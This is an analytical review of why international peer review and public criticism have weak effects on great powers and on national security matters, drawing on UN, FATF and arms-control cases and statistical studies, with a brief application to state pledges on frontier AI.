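# Limits of peer pressure on great powers and on national security matters

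## What international review is and how it is meant to change a state's conduct

International review is the practice of examining whether a government has kept its commitments and publishing the result. Governments review one another on human rights, corruption, money laundering, economic policy and the environment, mostly in fields where no court or police force could compel them to comply. The reviewed state (the state whose record the reviewers examine) can read the result and carry on as before. Why, then, would criticism from others lead a government to change its conduct when nobody can force it to?

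International reviews can be carried out by other states or by individual experts. *Peer Review*, Pagani's study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs dozens of peer reviews a year, defines the practice as a systematic assessment of one state's performance by other states, with the ultimate purpose of helping it improve its policies and meet agreed standards. In an expert review, individuals assess the state in their own name and take no instructions from a government. Naming and shaming, a wider term, means publicly criticising a government to put pressure on it over its conduct. Newspapers and rival states can do this, as can UN bodies. Reviews supply material for shaming, but many reviews are polite, and much shaming is not based on a review.

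Peer reviews usually cannot punish anyone. *Peer review and compliance with international anticorruption norms*, a 2021 study of the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, lists what they rely on instead: transparency about each state's performance, pressure from peers and the public, and learning during the evaluation. *Peer reviews*, a chapter on the OECD's practice, also separates benchmarking and collective learning from the more robust techniques of peer and public pressure. Learning helps a government that wants to improve but doesn't know how, while pressure is meant for one that knows how but is unwilling.

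Comley (2019) argues in *Peer review in the context of regional integration* that peer pressure rarely works unless others can convince a country that the policy serves its own national interest, and that the reviews that last concentrate on learning and support. Comley was writing about economic policy, where a reform that pleases the neighbours is often good for the country too. A government that believes a criticised practice protects it from attack already thinks the practice serves its national interest, so if Comley is right about economic policy, pressure should be even less effective on security matters.

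### Three procedures, from report to follow-up

The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) is the UN Human Rights Council's peer review of all 193 UN members. Each state is reviewed every four and a half years, according to UNHCR's *Universal Periodic Review Dashboard*. The reviewers work from a national report of up to 20 pages, a 10-page compilation of UN findings, and a 10-page summary of submissions from civil society groups and others. A dialogue of three and a half hours follows in Geneva. According to *States under review*, a guide by UPR Info, an organisation that promotes the mechanism, the reviewed state has 70 minutes to speak and the other states share 140, so if a hundred states speak, each has less than a minute and a half. Three rapporteurs, whom the Council picks by lot, help prepare the report on the review. The reviewed state sorts the recommendations into those it accepts ("supported")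 and those it does not ("noted"), and the full Council adopts the outcome. The next review is supposed to check what the state has done in response.

These rules leave the reviewed state a good deal of control. The founding text, which appears in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report to the General Assembly on the Fifth Session of the Council* (2007), calls for a non-confrontational process that fully involves the country under review. The state may ask for one rapporteur to come from its own region and may, once, ask for a replacement. The review can cover military conduct, since reviewers must take into account international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The text has only one vague provision on refusal to take part, which says that the Council will "address, as appropriate" cases of persistent non-cooperation after all efforts to encourage the state to cooperate have failed.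 UPR Info's *Strengthening the Universal Periodic Review* (2026) opposes holding a review without the state concerned, a question that became practical when the United States declined to take part in its own review in 2025. Although UPR Info supports the mechanism, the same paper complains that states often use the adoption stage to repeat old positions and that this stage risks becoming a formality.

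The ten UN human rights treaty bodies conduct expert review. Each is a committee of independent experts that monitors one treaty and reviews only the states that have joined it. Those states nominate and elect the committee's members for renewable four-year terms, according to the UN's *Human Rights Treaty Bodies*. A UN secretariat note (2014) divides the review into four steps: the state's report, a "constructive dialogue" with the committee, the concluding observations (the committee's published findings and recommendations), and follow-up. According to UN Nepal, some committees invite information from non-governmental organisations and UN agencies, and the committee checks for progress when it examines the state's next report. In 2011, four committees also had formal procedures for pursuing particular findings between reports (UN, 2011).

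The committees also lost over 30 per cent of their meeting time in 2025 amid the UN's cash crisis, according to UN Geneva (2026). ISHR, a human rights organisation, reported that 39 state reviews were postponed. A delayed review puts less pressure on a state, whatever its size or the subject, so a weak result may not be due to the state's power or to secrecy.

The third procedure is the mutual evaluation, a peer review run by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets and reviews rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, the process takes up to 18 months. The country first submits its laws and regulations, which a team of assessors from other countries and bodies checks against FATF's 40 Recommendations. The assessors then visit, and the country must show them that its system works in practice across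 11 areas. The burden of proof is on the country throughout. It may comment on the draft report and argue its case face to face, but it has no say in choosing the assessors and no vote when the Plenary, the meeting of FATF's members, discusses the ratings. Only a consensus of the other members can overrule the assessors. The report is usually published about two months after it is approved.

Follow-up is where FATF differs most from the UN procedures. Countries have three years to fix the deficiencies, and under the procedures that FATF (2022) last amended in June 2026, those that fail automatically face a range of measures, which can include public statements of concern. The original April 2022 text, in which FATF (2022) openly listed "sufficient peer pressure and accountability" among the aims of follow-up, sets out how this escalates for countries with the most serious problems:

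1. FATF names the country publicly as under review, once it has agreed to a plan of repairs.
2. If the country will not commit to the plan or makes too little progress, FATF calls on its members to advise their banks to apply extra checks in proportion to the risk.
3. If the failure continues, FATF may call for countermeasures.

Under that text, a country also becomes subject to this closer review if it takes no part in FATF or its regional counterparts, or if it blocks timely publication of its report. Great powers are a harder case because each public statement needs consensus in the Plenary, where both the United States and China have seats.

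"The state acted on the recommendation" means something different in each procedure. A state chooses which UPR recommendations to support, so it may already have been planning the reforms it accepts. A treaty body can issue findings without the state's consent, but it cannot attach a penalty to them. FATF can publish a bad rating over a country's objection, and the country may face real consequences as a result.

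### What criticism can cost

Criticism can cause a government trouble at home when voters, courts, legislators or opposition parties use a finding against it. It can also lead banks, donors or trading partners to penalise the state. And it can lower the state's standing abroad, so that other governments trust it less, follow its lead less readily or hesitate to be seen as its ally.

FATF's escalation works mainly through the second of these costs. The UPR and the treaty bodies cannot rely on banks to apply pressure, so they depend on the other two, although a donor may take a UN report into account. A review could therefore fail with one government and succeed with another even if both receive identical findings.

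### Power and secrecy as separate explanations

Peer pressure might be weaker when the reviewed state is a great power or when the subject is a national security matter. "Great power" here means a state with the military and economic weight to absorb or return most outside pressure. These are chiefly the United States, China and Russia, and before 1991 the Soviet Union. A "national security matter" is one that concerns a state's defence, intelligence work or military capability, where the government has a reason, good or bad, to keep the evidence from outsiders. The two features are independent in principle, since small states also have armies and intelligence services, and great powers also have schools and banks. Combining them gives four kinds of case.

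| | National security matter | Other matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Great power** | UN committees question the United States about detention and interrogation after 2001 | FATF evaluates how the United States or China polices its banks |
| **Weaker state** | A UN committee questions a small state about its intelligence service | A small state receives UPR recommendations on its schools |

Most of the famous failures of review are in the top left cell, where great powers are reviewed on security matters. They are poor evidence about causes because these governments are powerful enough to ignore criticism and can also withhold the facts. Suppose, for illustration, that weaker states act on 40 of every 100 findings about ordinary matters, and great powers act on 10 of every 100 findings about security. Power, secrecy or both could explain the gap, and the other two cells are needed to tell which.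 If great powers also act on 40 of 100 ordinary findings while weaker states act on 10 of 100 security findings, secrecy explains the whole gap. If those two figures are reversed, power explains it. If both figures are 40, review fails only when power and secrecy are combined.

Real cases do not fit these columns so neatly. FATF covers terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction, which are ordinarily considered security matters, but its assessors look largely at laws, regulators and banks. It therefore belongs in the right-hand column, though the fit is imperfect. Governments can also move a case to the left-hand column by classifying the file. There is also a selection effect, because the cases people study are not a random sample. A superpower that defies a UN committee over torture makes news around the world, but a list of well-known cases will miss one that quietly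 amends a banking rule after a bad rating.

The distinction matters for artificial intelligence. Under some proposals, governments would make pledges about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and review would be relied on to hold them to those pledges. Few states lead the field, and the two foremost, the United States and China, both treat the technology as strategic. Several AI agreements already exclude military and national security uses. Such a review would therefore have to work in the top left cell, where the record looks worst, and the right remedy depends on why it looks that way. If power is the main obstacle, the designers need penalties large enough to affect even a very large economy. If secrecy is the main obstacle, heavier penalties would not solve the problem, because the designers need ways for a government to prove that it kept a pledge without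 revealing the details of its models to rivals.

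## Theories of why power and secrecy weaken outside pressure

### The argument from power

One theory holds that powerful states can resist outside pressure because they depend less on other countries. The political scientist Rochelle Terman writes in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that countries rely on one another for security cooperation, trade, seats in international organisations and prestige. In a passage that Inside Story quotes, she adds that others can withdraw or withhold these goods from a government whose conduct they dislike. The threat is stronger when the government badly needs the goods. A state that gets a fifth of its budget from one donor has to take seriously any hint about next year's aid. No donor funds the United States or China in this way, and a trading partner that cut off either of them would lose one of its largest customers.

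A great power can also deter criticism through the threat of retaliation or through economic influence. In an essay for Public Seminar, Terman attributes the silence of many Muslim nations about China's abuse of the Uighurs to fear of retribution. Aloisi (2024), in a review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, points instead to Chinese investment and influence. States that are not great powers can have some of this leverage too. Saudi Arabia threatened the United States with economic retaliation after criticism over the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

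In peer review, the governments that might criticize a state also review it, so their silence directly affects the findings. Governments that depend on a great power can shield it when they speak in its review, make recommendations to it and vote on resolutions about it. A great power may also protect friendly governments. Keen (2025), in another review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, recalls that Sri Lanka's ties with China and other countries limited Western leverage during its government's assault on the Tamil Tiger rebels.

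Finally, a great power can weaken outside pressure by threatening to leave the body that reviews it. A small state that leaves loses its say there and the body carries on much as before, but a great power's departure may deprive the body of money, authority and a member whose conduct it most needed to examine. The other members therefore have a reason to offer concessions, so the threat can be useful even to a government that means to stay. But leaving has disadvantages for great powers too, because they lose their vote and rivals can gain influence in their absence.

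### Allies, rivals and backlash

Terman argues that the effect of criticism depends on the relationship between critic and target, which is not quite a theory of power. An ally's criticism is more credible because the ally takes a risk by making it, and the target has a reason to give way, to protect the partnership. A rival risks little, looks as if it is trying to do damage, and has no friendship to withdraw. Governments therefore criticise rivals often and harshly but allies seldom and gently, so most shaming happens where it is least likely to work.

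Governments keep criticising other states because changing the target's conduct is only one of their aims. In Aloisi's account of the book, a government may also want credit for upholding a norm, or may want to stigmatise an adversary. It can achieve either of those aims even if the target doesn't change its conduct. The target can comply, deflect the charge by minimising or justifying what it did, or defy the critic openly and sometimes step up the violation. Defiance benefits the target's government when the public at home sees foreign criticism as an attempt at domination.

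Uganda is one of Terman's main cases of backlash. Western donors suspended aid over a bill against homosexuality that in some versions carried the death penalty, but the Ugandan legislature passed it anyway, and President Museveni signed it in 2014. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from power, in which dependence produces compliance. The Ugandan journalist Andrew Mwenda, whom Keen quotes from Terman's book, thought Museveni signed because of President Obama's public threat, though one journalist's reading of a president's motives is thin evidence.

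The Saudi case is more encouraging, because the kingdom released some political dissidents after American criticism over Khashoggi's death. The releases fit Terman's theory, since Saudi Arabia had a valuable partnership to protect. She also argues that sustained pressure from the Biden administration would have brought wider reform, but nobody can test that claim.

The theory also implies that outside pressure on great powers is usually weak, but for a different reason. Rivals criticise them freely, with little effect. When the United States accused China of persecution in Xinjiang, China answered by pointing to America's treatment of its own minorities. Client states keep quiet. That leaves allies who are close enough to be credible and strong enough to matter, and the United States has many more of these than China or Russia. It might therefore respond to pressure from Britain or Japan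 even though the argument from power alone gives it no reason to. Keen agrees with most of this but warns that quiet engagement can become complicity, as he thinks it did in Sri Lanka. He also credits belated public exposure with helping to end Sudan's famine in the late 1980s.

### The argument from secrecy

The argument from secrecy would hold even among equally powerful states. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, compares economics and security, two fields in which no world government enforces the rules, and finds much more cooperation in economics. He uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better in a single round by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Over many rounds, each player can punish the other's cheating later, and cooperation can last if both care enough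 about the future.

Repeated dealings sustain cooperation more easily in trade than in security. A government whose partner breaks a tariff agreement loses some sales and can retaliate the next year, but a military betrayal may leave the victim unable to retaliate. Lipson, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, thinks that a state can more often withstand a partner's cheating in economic matters. Lipson also calls monitoring a recurrent obstacle to security cooperation, and notes that opponents of SALT II, the 1979 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, stressed how hard it would be to verify compliance. A review every four or five years may be enough for export subsidies but would come far too late for a surprise deployment of missiles.

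States seldom let inspectors in to win their rivals' trust, even when both sides would save the cost of an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a transparency-security trade-off. An inspection that shows a base holds no banned weapons also shows a rival how to attack the base.

In their model, state A watches state B, which could arm, and A rewards B for staying unarmed. B will not cheat in secret if

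δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is what the attempt costs. S is the surplus both sides gain by avoiding an arms race or war. W is what a newly armed B could expect from a conflict, V is what B gets if A catches and punishes it, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is the largest reward A can offer, multiplied by the chance that B loses it by cheating. The right side is B's temptation to cheat. B does better by complying if monitoring is good enough, so A cannot trust the deal below some minimum level of openness.

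There is also a maximum amount of inspection that B will accept. The more A sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and B knows that beyond some point A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its word. A deal is possible only if the minimum inspection needed to detect cheating does not exceed this maximum. Small, quickly built weapons that resemble civilian goods raise the minimum, and other secrets at the same site lower the maximum. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons. They show that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, some level of it would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

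Iraq is the most telling of their cases because it was a weak state, under sanctions and the threat of attack, and could not afford to ignore pressure. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt. The case is good evidence that secrecy can defeat outside pressure even when the state under pressure is weak.

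Between the world wars, Britain accepted limits on battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but resisted inspection of its land and air forces. Its ministers feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were and that France would stop believing in British protection.

Great powers can accept inspection under the right conditions, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the INF Treaty, which eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Talks had failed in the early 1980s, when Washington proposed inspections anywhere at any time and then decided that it could not accept them itself. In the second round, American negotiators asked for access to a single production facility and devised a sensor that would recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile concluded that its generals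 were protecting waste and incompetence more than military strength.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all arming over two centuries, but the trade-off need not have caused all of that arming. In a later book, Vaynman traces openings for arms control to uncertainty created by domestic political change, such as a new leader, and the second round of missile talks began in the year Mikhail Gorbachev took power. The cases also concern negotiated limits on weapons, so they explain why a government refuses inspections better than they explain how it reacts when others criticise it for refusing.

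### Reviewers who can keep a secret

Reviewers can sometimes get evidence from a third government, but that government may withhold it to protect its own secrets. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), call this the disclosure dilemma, in which a state would gain by exposing a violation but would lose if others learned how it knew. After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders had the graves destroyed and the remains scattered. According to an earlier draft of the book's theory chapter, the United States had clear signs in 1978 that Pakistan was misleading it about a nuclear weapons programme, but kept them to itself. The problem also arises outside security. When Brazil accused Canada of subsidising its aircraft industry, Canada withheld much of the information that could have helped to clear it.

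Their remedy is a body that receives such evidence in confidence, has its own experts check it and publishes only the conclusion. Almost half of international organisations have some process of this kind. The main test is Carnegie and Carson's *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), which combines new data on intelligence that states gave to the International Atomic Energy Agency with an analysis of every case of nuclear proliferation. When the agency improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The events that prompted the reform may also have made states readier to share. But *International Trade*, a chapter of the 2020 book, reports a similar pattern in a very different field, where better safeguards at the World Trade Organization drew out more information and increased trade cooperation in the industries concerned.

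Confidentiality does much less to curb the advantage of powerful states. In another chapter, *War Crimes*, Carnegie and Carson show that confidentiality protections at the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda led the United States to share considerable intelligence when it had a political interest in the prosecution. A state with the best satellites can choose whose violations the reviewers hear about, and it is unlikely to volunteer its own. Confidentiality also weakens shaming, because the public has to take the conclusion on trust. A confidential review of frontier AI would have both problems.

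### Pressure from home and the wish to lead

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons focuses on pressure from inside the reviewed state. She argues that a ratified treaty can change the government's agenda, give courts a rule to apply and give citizens a reason to organise. People mobilise when they value a right and think they can win, and a treaty can improve their chances. It also makes some excuses less plausible. For example, a government that has promised equal schooling cannot easily blame a shortage of money for educating boys ahead of girls. On this view, a UN finding is mainly useful to lawyers, campaigners or opposition legislators in the country concerned.

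The theory that domestic courts and citizens enforce treaties is a serious challenge to the argument from power. Trade threats and the votes of client states in Geneva can help a government resist foreign pressure, but they don't help it against its own courts or legislature. A large, rich country may even have more lawyers and newspapers ready to use a finding. But the theory depends on courts that can rule against the government and citizens who are free to organise. The United States has both and China has neither to a comparable degree, so the theory applies more to the United States. A government can also avoid this domestic pressure by not ratifying the treaty.

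Terman doubts that foreign pressure always helps people in the targeted country. Aloisi recounts Terman's example of Amina Lawal, whom a Nigerian court sentenced to death by stoning for adultery in 2002. The international campaign spread errors about the case, and local activists who suffered retaliation for their links to it asked the foreigners to stop. Secrecy is another obstacle, because a plaintiff can't sue over a programme that nobody outside the government knows about.

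Terman told UChicago News that states depend on one another for status, esteem and recognition as well as for security and trade. A great power that wants to write the rules for others needs them to believe it will follow those rules itself, so a damaging finding may hurt its standing more than that of a small state that claims to lead nobody. But the audience may not share the critics' standards, and criticism hurts a government's standing only to the extent that it risks losing followers. Russia's law against homosexuality drew Western condemnation before the 2014 Winter Olympics, and according to Aloisi it strengthened Vladimir Putin at home and won him some support abroad.

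### A worked example

A single inequality can hold most of these theories. A government changes course when

p × (H + M + R) > G + D

where p is the chance of exposure, and H, M and R are the three costs of criticism already described: trouble at home, outside penalties and lost standing abroad. G is the benefit the government gets from the conduct. D is the security cost of disclosure, meaning what it loses by letting outsiders see enough to believe that it has changed. All the numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

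| Case | p | H | M | R | Expected cost | G + D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid-dependent state, ordinary matter | 0.8 | 10 | 50 | 15 | 60 | 40 + 0 | Changes course |
| Great power, same matter | 0.8 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 24 | 40 + 0 | Carries on |
| Great power with strong courts and a claim to lead, same matter | 0.8 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 48 | 40 + 0 | Changes course |
| That same great power, secret programme | 0.2 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 12 | 40 + 20 | Carries on |
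| Aid-dependent state, secret programme | 0.2 | 10 | 50 | 15 | 15 | 40 + 20 | Carries on |

Power lowers M, from 50 to 5 between the top two rows. Strong courts and a claim to leadership can make up for that by raising H and R. Secrecy lowers p and adds D, and in this example it defeats pressure on both the weak state and the strong one.

Penalties alone would make the great power change course on its secret programme only if M rose from 5 to more than 245. Inspections that raised p to 0.8 would bring the expected cost to 48, still below the threshold of 60. If the inspectors could also keep their findings confidential, so that D fell from 20 to 5, the threshold would drop to 45 and the government would change course.

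The backlash Terman describes can make H negative. Suppose criticism brings the leader of the aid-dependent state support worth 20, so H is −20 instead of 10. The three costs then add up to 45, the expected cost on the ordinary matter is 36, and the state defies its donors.

### Where the predictions differ

If power weakens outside pressure, strong states should respond less than weak ones on ordinary subjects, and a country should become less responsive on the same subjects as it grows richer and less dependent. If secrecy weakens outside pressure, a state should respond less on security matters than on ordinary subjects.

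If the secrecy theories are right, a better inspection method or a more trustworthy secretariat should make governments more open to review on security subjects, even if the balance of power stays the same.

A test of Terman's theory would vary the critic while keeping the target and the finding the same. If the theory is right, an ally's criticism should have more influence than a rival's, and a rival's criticism should sometimes make the conduct worse. Neither power nor secrecy alone would give reason to expect this. Researchers can look for the pattern in cross-country statistics.

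Simmons's theory predicts that great powers will differ from one another according to their courts and their citizens' freedom to organise. It also predicts that change will follow a domestic lawsuit or campaign even where no foreign government has made a threat. The argument from standing predicts the opposite of the argument from power. When a great power is asking others to follow its lead on an issue, it should respond to criticism more readily than a small state would.

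## Statistical studies of which governments respond to public criticism

Nearly all the large statistical studies relevant to these predictions concern human rights, where researchers have decades of yearly ratings of governments' conduct and can count the press releases, articles and UN resolutions that criticize those governments. These studies test naming and shaming in general, not peer review specifically.

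### Better elections, continuing violence

Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was the first global analysis and covers 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She measured criticism from three sources: Amnesty International's press releases and background reports, articles about human rights in Newsweek and The Economist, and condemnations by the UN Commission on Human Rights, the forerunner of today's Human Rights Council. She scored each country from 0 to 3 for each year, according to how many of the three had criticised it.

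For conduct she used two ratings, in which higher numbers mean worse behaviour. A rating from 0 to 8 covers what she calls political terror: killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. A rating from 0 to 6 covers abuses of political rights, such as interference in elections. In simplified form, her equation is

conduct this year = a × conduct in earlier years + b × criticism last year + c × other conditions last year + error

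The other conditions include wealth, population, democracy, war and treaty membership. The equation includes earlier conduct because a government that tortured people last year will probably do so again, regardless of who criticizes it. The studies focus on b, which is negative if abuse tends to fall after criticism and positive if it tends to rise.

For terror, b was positive for every source but statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance) only for Amnesty. Even that effect is small. Going from the least to the most Amnesty attention in the data corresponds to a rise of about a tenth of a point on the eight-point scale the following year. For political rights, the estimates were close to zero or slightly negative, and none was significant.

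Her main finding, that criticised governments often improve political rights while violence continues or grows, therefore depends on further tests she ran. Three years after criticism, the political rights rating was 0.07 points better, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Five years after, the terror rating was 0.21 points worse. When she tested each kind of terror separately, torture and disappearances both rose significantly after criticism.

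The evidence that political rights improved is weaker than the evidence that terror rose. In a smaller sample of 40 countries with complete data, political rights improved in the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. But when Hafner-Burton compared each country only with its own record in other years, none of those improvements remained statistically significant, while the rise in terror in the Americas did. Because critics choose their targets, she also tried to correct for that choice using factors that should affect how much criticism a country gets but not how it behaves. For terror, those factors predicted criticism too weakly for the test to be conclusive.

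Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for the pattern and finds both in Nigeria. General Sani Abacha, who seized power there in 1993, held local elections partly in response to outside pressure, an easy concession that he cancelled out by terrorising citizens to keep them from the polls. Olusegun Obasanjo, who won the presidency after Abacha's death, seems to have lacked the capacity to prevent violence rather than the will. He opened investigations into past abuses and began to restructure the police, but could not stop ethnic and local fighting that killed almost 1,000 people within a few months.

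The split between elections and violence also seems to fit the argument from secrecy, since foreigners can watch elections but not interrogations. Hafner-Burton could not test this because she had no measure of how well governments hid their abuses. Researchers coded the terror ratings from the US State Department's annual reports, which may get fuller once a country attracts attention, making violence appear to rise. She also concedes that criticised governments may have used less terror than they would have without the criticism.

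Her analysis provides little evidence about whether powerful governments respond differently to criticism. She controlled for wealth and population but did not test whether either changes how a government responds. She also controlled separately for six countries that attract unusual publicity, including China, Russia and the United States, and got similar results. The great powers therefore probably do not account for the general pattern, but they could still respond more or less than other countries.

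She did test a version of Simmons's theory of domestic pressure. Democracies behaved no better after criticism than other states, and states that had ratified human rights treaties often did worse on political rights. These results are only weak evidence against the theory, because a yes-or-no measure of democracy is a crude stand-in for independent courts and organised campaigners.

### An effect that lasts months

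An annual rating can easily miss a brief improvement. In *Shame on You* (2008), Franklin instead examined how governments in seven Latin American countries responded to 873 protests and other challenges between 1981 and 1995. After human rights criticism, they repressed later challenges less. According to *Criticism Didn't Last*, PoliSciData's short summary of the article, the reduction occurred where governments had relatively strong economic ties with other nations, and it lasted less than six months.

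Hafner-Burton found more political terror after criticism in the same region, but both results can be true. She compared one year with the next, so most of a six-month effect would have faded before she measured it. A government can also treat demonstrators less harshly without treating prisoners any better.

Of these studies, Franklin's comes closest to testing whether economic exposure makes a government change its conduct, and it finds that exposure does so temporarily. However, none of his seven countries was a great power, and a country can have economic ties without being dependent on them.

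His results are discouraging for UN review. Criticism from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), religious groups and foreign governments had more effect than criticism from intergovernmental bodies, and an effect that fades in six months would disappear well before a state's next Universal Periodic Review.

### Help from groups at home and from other countries

Amanda Murdie and David Davis (2012) used Reuters reports to record the actions of more than 400 human rights organisations towards governments, such as a demand Human Rights Watch made of the Macedonian government on 1 November 2001. In *Shaming and blaming*, a summary for OpenGlobalRights, they report that criticism alone does not lead to better human rights performance. Governments' conduct improved when criticism coincided with the presence of human rights organisations inside the country, or with pressure from other states,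 organisations or individuals.

The domestic condition, like Simmons's theory, implies that change is more likely in the United States than in China. The result therefore supports the argument from power only for pressure from abroad, and it partly supports Simmons's theory, which Hafner-Burton's test did not. But organisations may set up where governments are already becoming more tolerant, in which case some of the improvement would have happened without them.

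*Makers and Shapers* (Davis, Murdie and Steinmetz 2012) argues that worsening abuse does not by itself reduce the number of people in repressive states who believe that their government respects human rights. Citizens first need to be told about the abuse, and criticism from organisations supplies that information. If so, the groups that publicise abuse matter most where the government controls the news, but those governments can also most easily keep them out.

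Criticism can also lead to penalties from abroad. *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions* (Murdie and Peksen, 2013) found that the activities of human rights organisations make sanctions against repressive governments more likely, mainly because the organisations supply information to other states rather than strengthen local opposition. *The impact of human rights ingo shaming on humanitarian interventions* (Murdie and Peksen, 2014) studied all non-Western countries from 1990 to 2005 and found that criticism also made outside military intervention more likely. A government with nuclear weapons has almost no reason to fear that criticism will lead to intervention, though a small state has some.

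### Whether criticism costs a government its aid

The obvious reason to expect poorer states to respond to criticism is that they could lose foreign aid. This pressure works only if donors cut aid to criticised governments and the cut, or the fear of it, improves those governments' conduct. Researchers have closely studied whether donors cut aid, but have done very little work on whether the cuts or the fear of them improve conduct.

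In *The Cost of Shame* (2009), Lebovic and Voeten note that a single donor often has little incentive to punish an abusive government, and ask whether lenders owned by many states, such as the World Bank, do so instead. According to Nielsen's summary in *Rewarding Human Rights* (2013), powerful members press these agencies to withdraw aid from abusive states but are unwilling to make further cuts in the aid they give directly. Acting through the World Bank probably does less damage to a donor's relationship with the recipient. The United States does not borrow from the World Bank, so other members cannot penalise it this way.

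Nielsen thought earlier researchers had missed many aid cuts because they added all kinds of aid together. He examined aid from 17 donors to 118 developing countries between 1981 and 2004, and separated economic aid (for roads, industry and government budgets) from aid for health, schools and human rights projects. When a country's rating for killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment worsened by one point out of eight, economic aid fell by about 6 per cent. Aid for social services and for human rights and democracy did not fall significantly, apparently because donors want to punish the government without hurting its poorest citizens.

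Donors punished some governments more than others. The table gives Nielsen's estimates of how economic aid changes after a one-point worsening, for recipients with different ties to the donor.

| Recipient's position | Change in economic aid |
|---|---|
| No alliance with the donor | about −7% |
| Military ally of the donor | slight increase |
| Votes with the donor on nearly every UN vote | +9% |
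| Votes with the donor about half the time | −6% |
| Votes against the donor nearly every time | −22% |
| Borders an ally of the donor, but is not an ally itself | −14% |

Nielsen's finding that donors spare allies and UN voting partners held up in nearly all of his alternative tests, but the extra penalty for an ally's neighbours did not. He also found that countries lost over 15 per cent when the New York Times covered their abuses very heavily, against 6 per cent when it ignored them. This difference was not significant in many of the alternative tests, which matters because press coverage is his only measure of criticism. The rest of the analysis shows how donors react to abuse, whether or not anyone has publicly condemned it.

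Donors with better human rights records were no more likely to cut aid, and Nielsen concludes that interest explains the pattern better than principle. When a government decides whether to ignore its critics, who its friends are may therefore matter more than how poor it is. This fits Terman's point that governments go easy on their allies. Even a weak state can escape the penalty if it has a powerful friend.

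Esarey and DeMeritt (2017), in *Political Context and the Consequences of Naming and Shaming*, come closest to asking whether reliance on aid makes a country more vulnerable to public criticism. Contrary to the usual assumption that it does, they found that after UN condemnation, aid fell for governments that had been receiving small amounts but stayed the same or rose for those that had been receiving a great deal.

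Esarey and DeMeritt explain this result by describing aid as a bargain between donor and recipient. A donor gives more when it wants a military base or its voters care about the recipient, and those same interests keep it from ending the relationship over a UN resolution. The countries that depend most on aid may therefore be the ones whose donors are least willing to cut them off. The size of an aid package is an imperfect measure of dependence, since 100 million dollars matters far more to a small economy than to a large one. Still, anyone who claims that criticism works best on the most aid-dependent governments has to explain this result. Esarey and DeMeritt also found no fall in total direct aid after criticism by NGOs.

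When a government is criticised, some donors respond by giving it less control over aid, often rather than cutting the aid. Dietrich and Murdie (2017), in *Human rights shaming through INGOs and foreign aid delivery*, studied OECD donors from 2004 to 2010. After international NGOs criticised a government, minor powers sent a larger share of their aid through channels that bypassed it, but the major powers, which have the most leverage, did not. *UN Human Rights Shaming and Foreign Aid Allocation* (2021) reports a similar shift towards NGOs after criticism in the UN Human Rights Council, more pronounced where the media covered the case, and no reduction in government-to-government aid.

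None of these studies shows that losing aid made a government behave better. Nielsen leaves that question to later research, but notes that work on trade sanctions gives little ground for optimism, since sanctions may even increase repression. His estimates also suggest that the penalty is modest. If a government gets a fifth of its budget from donors and all of them cut economic aid by 7 per cent, it loses at most 1.4 per cent of its budget. A ruler who thinks that torture keeps him in power might well accept that loss.

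These figures may also overstate the penalty a government risks today. Hafner-Burton's data end in 2000 and Nielsen's in 2004, and *Foreign Aid Withdrawals and Suspensions* (2024) cites work suggesting that donors have become more timid with assertive authoritarian governments. It also asks whether attaching political conditions to aid was ever an effective way to discipline recipients.

### Which governments get criticised

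Great powers might seem unresponsive simply because nobody dares to criticise them. This is partly true at the UN, at least for the Cold War. *The Politics of Shame* (2006), an earlier article by Lebovic and Voeten, examined which countries the Commission on Human Rights condemned from 1977 to 2001. According to Hafner-Burton's account of their findings, power politics and partisan ties mattered less after the Cold War, when the Commission's choices depended more on countries' treaty commitments, military capabilities and participation in cooperative work such as peacekeeping.

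NGOs and the press do criticize powerful countries. Hafner-Burton cites research on 148 countries from 1986 to 2000 that found Amnesty reported more on powerful countries and on those where Western governments were complicit, for instance through military assistance. Newsweek and The Economist wrote more about countries that were richer, more populous or more abusive. Of the eleven countries with the worst possible rating for political terror in 2000, only China, Russia and Sierra Leone were among Amnesty's ten main targets. The United States and Britain were also among the ten, despite much milder ratings.

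Any response by a great power is hard to detect because critics write about the United States and China every year, leaving few years of light criticism to compare with years of heavy criticism. The ratings can also miss changes in a government's behavior. The United States was already near the good end of the scale and had little room to improve. China was already at the bad end in 2000, so its score could not get worse if it reacted with a crackdown. A concession such as the release of a few prisoners might not change either country's rating.

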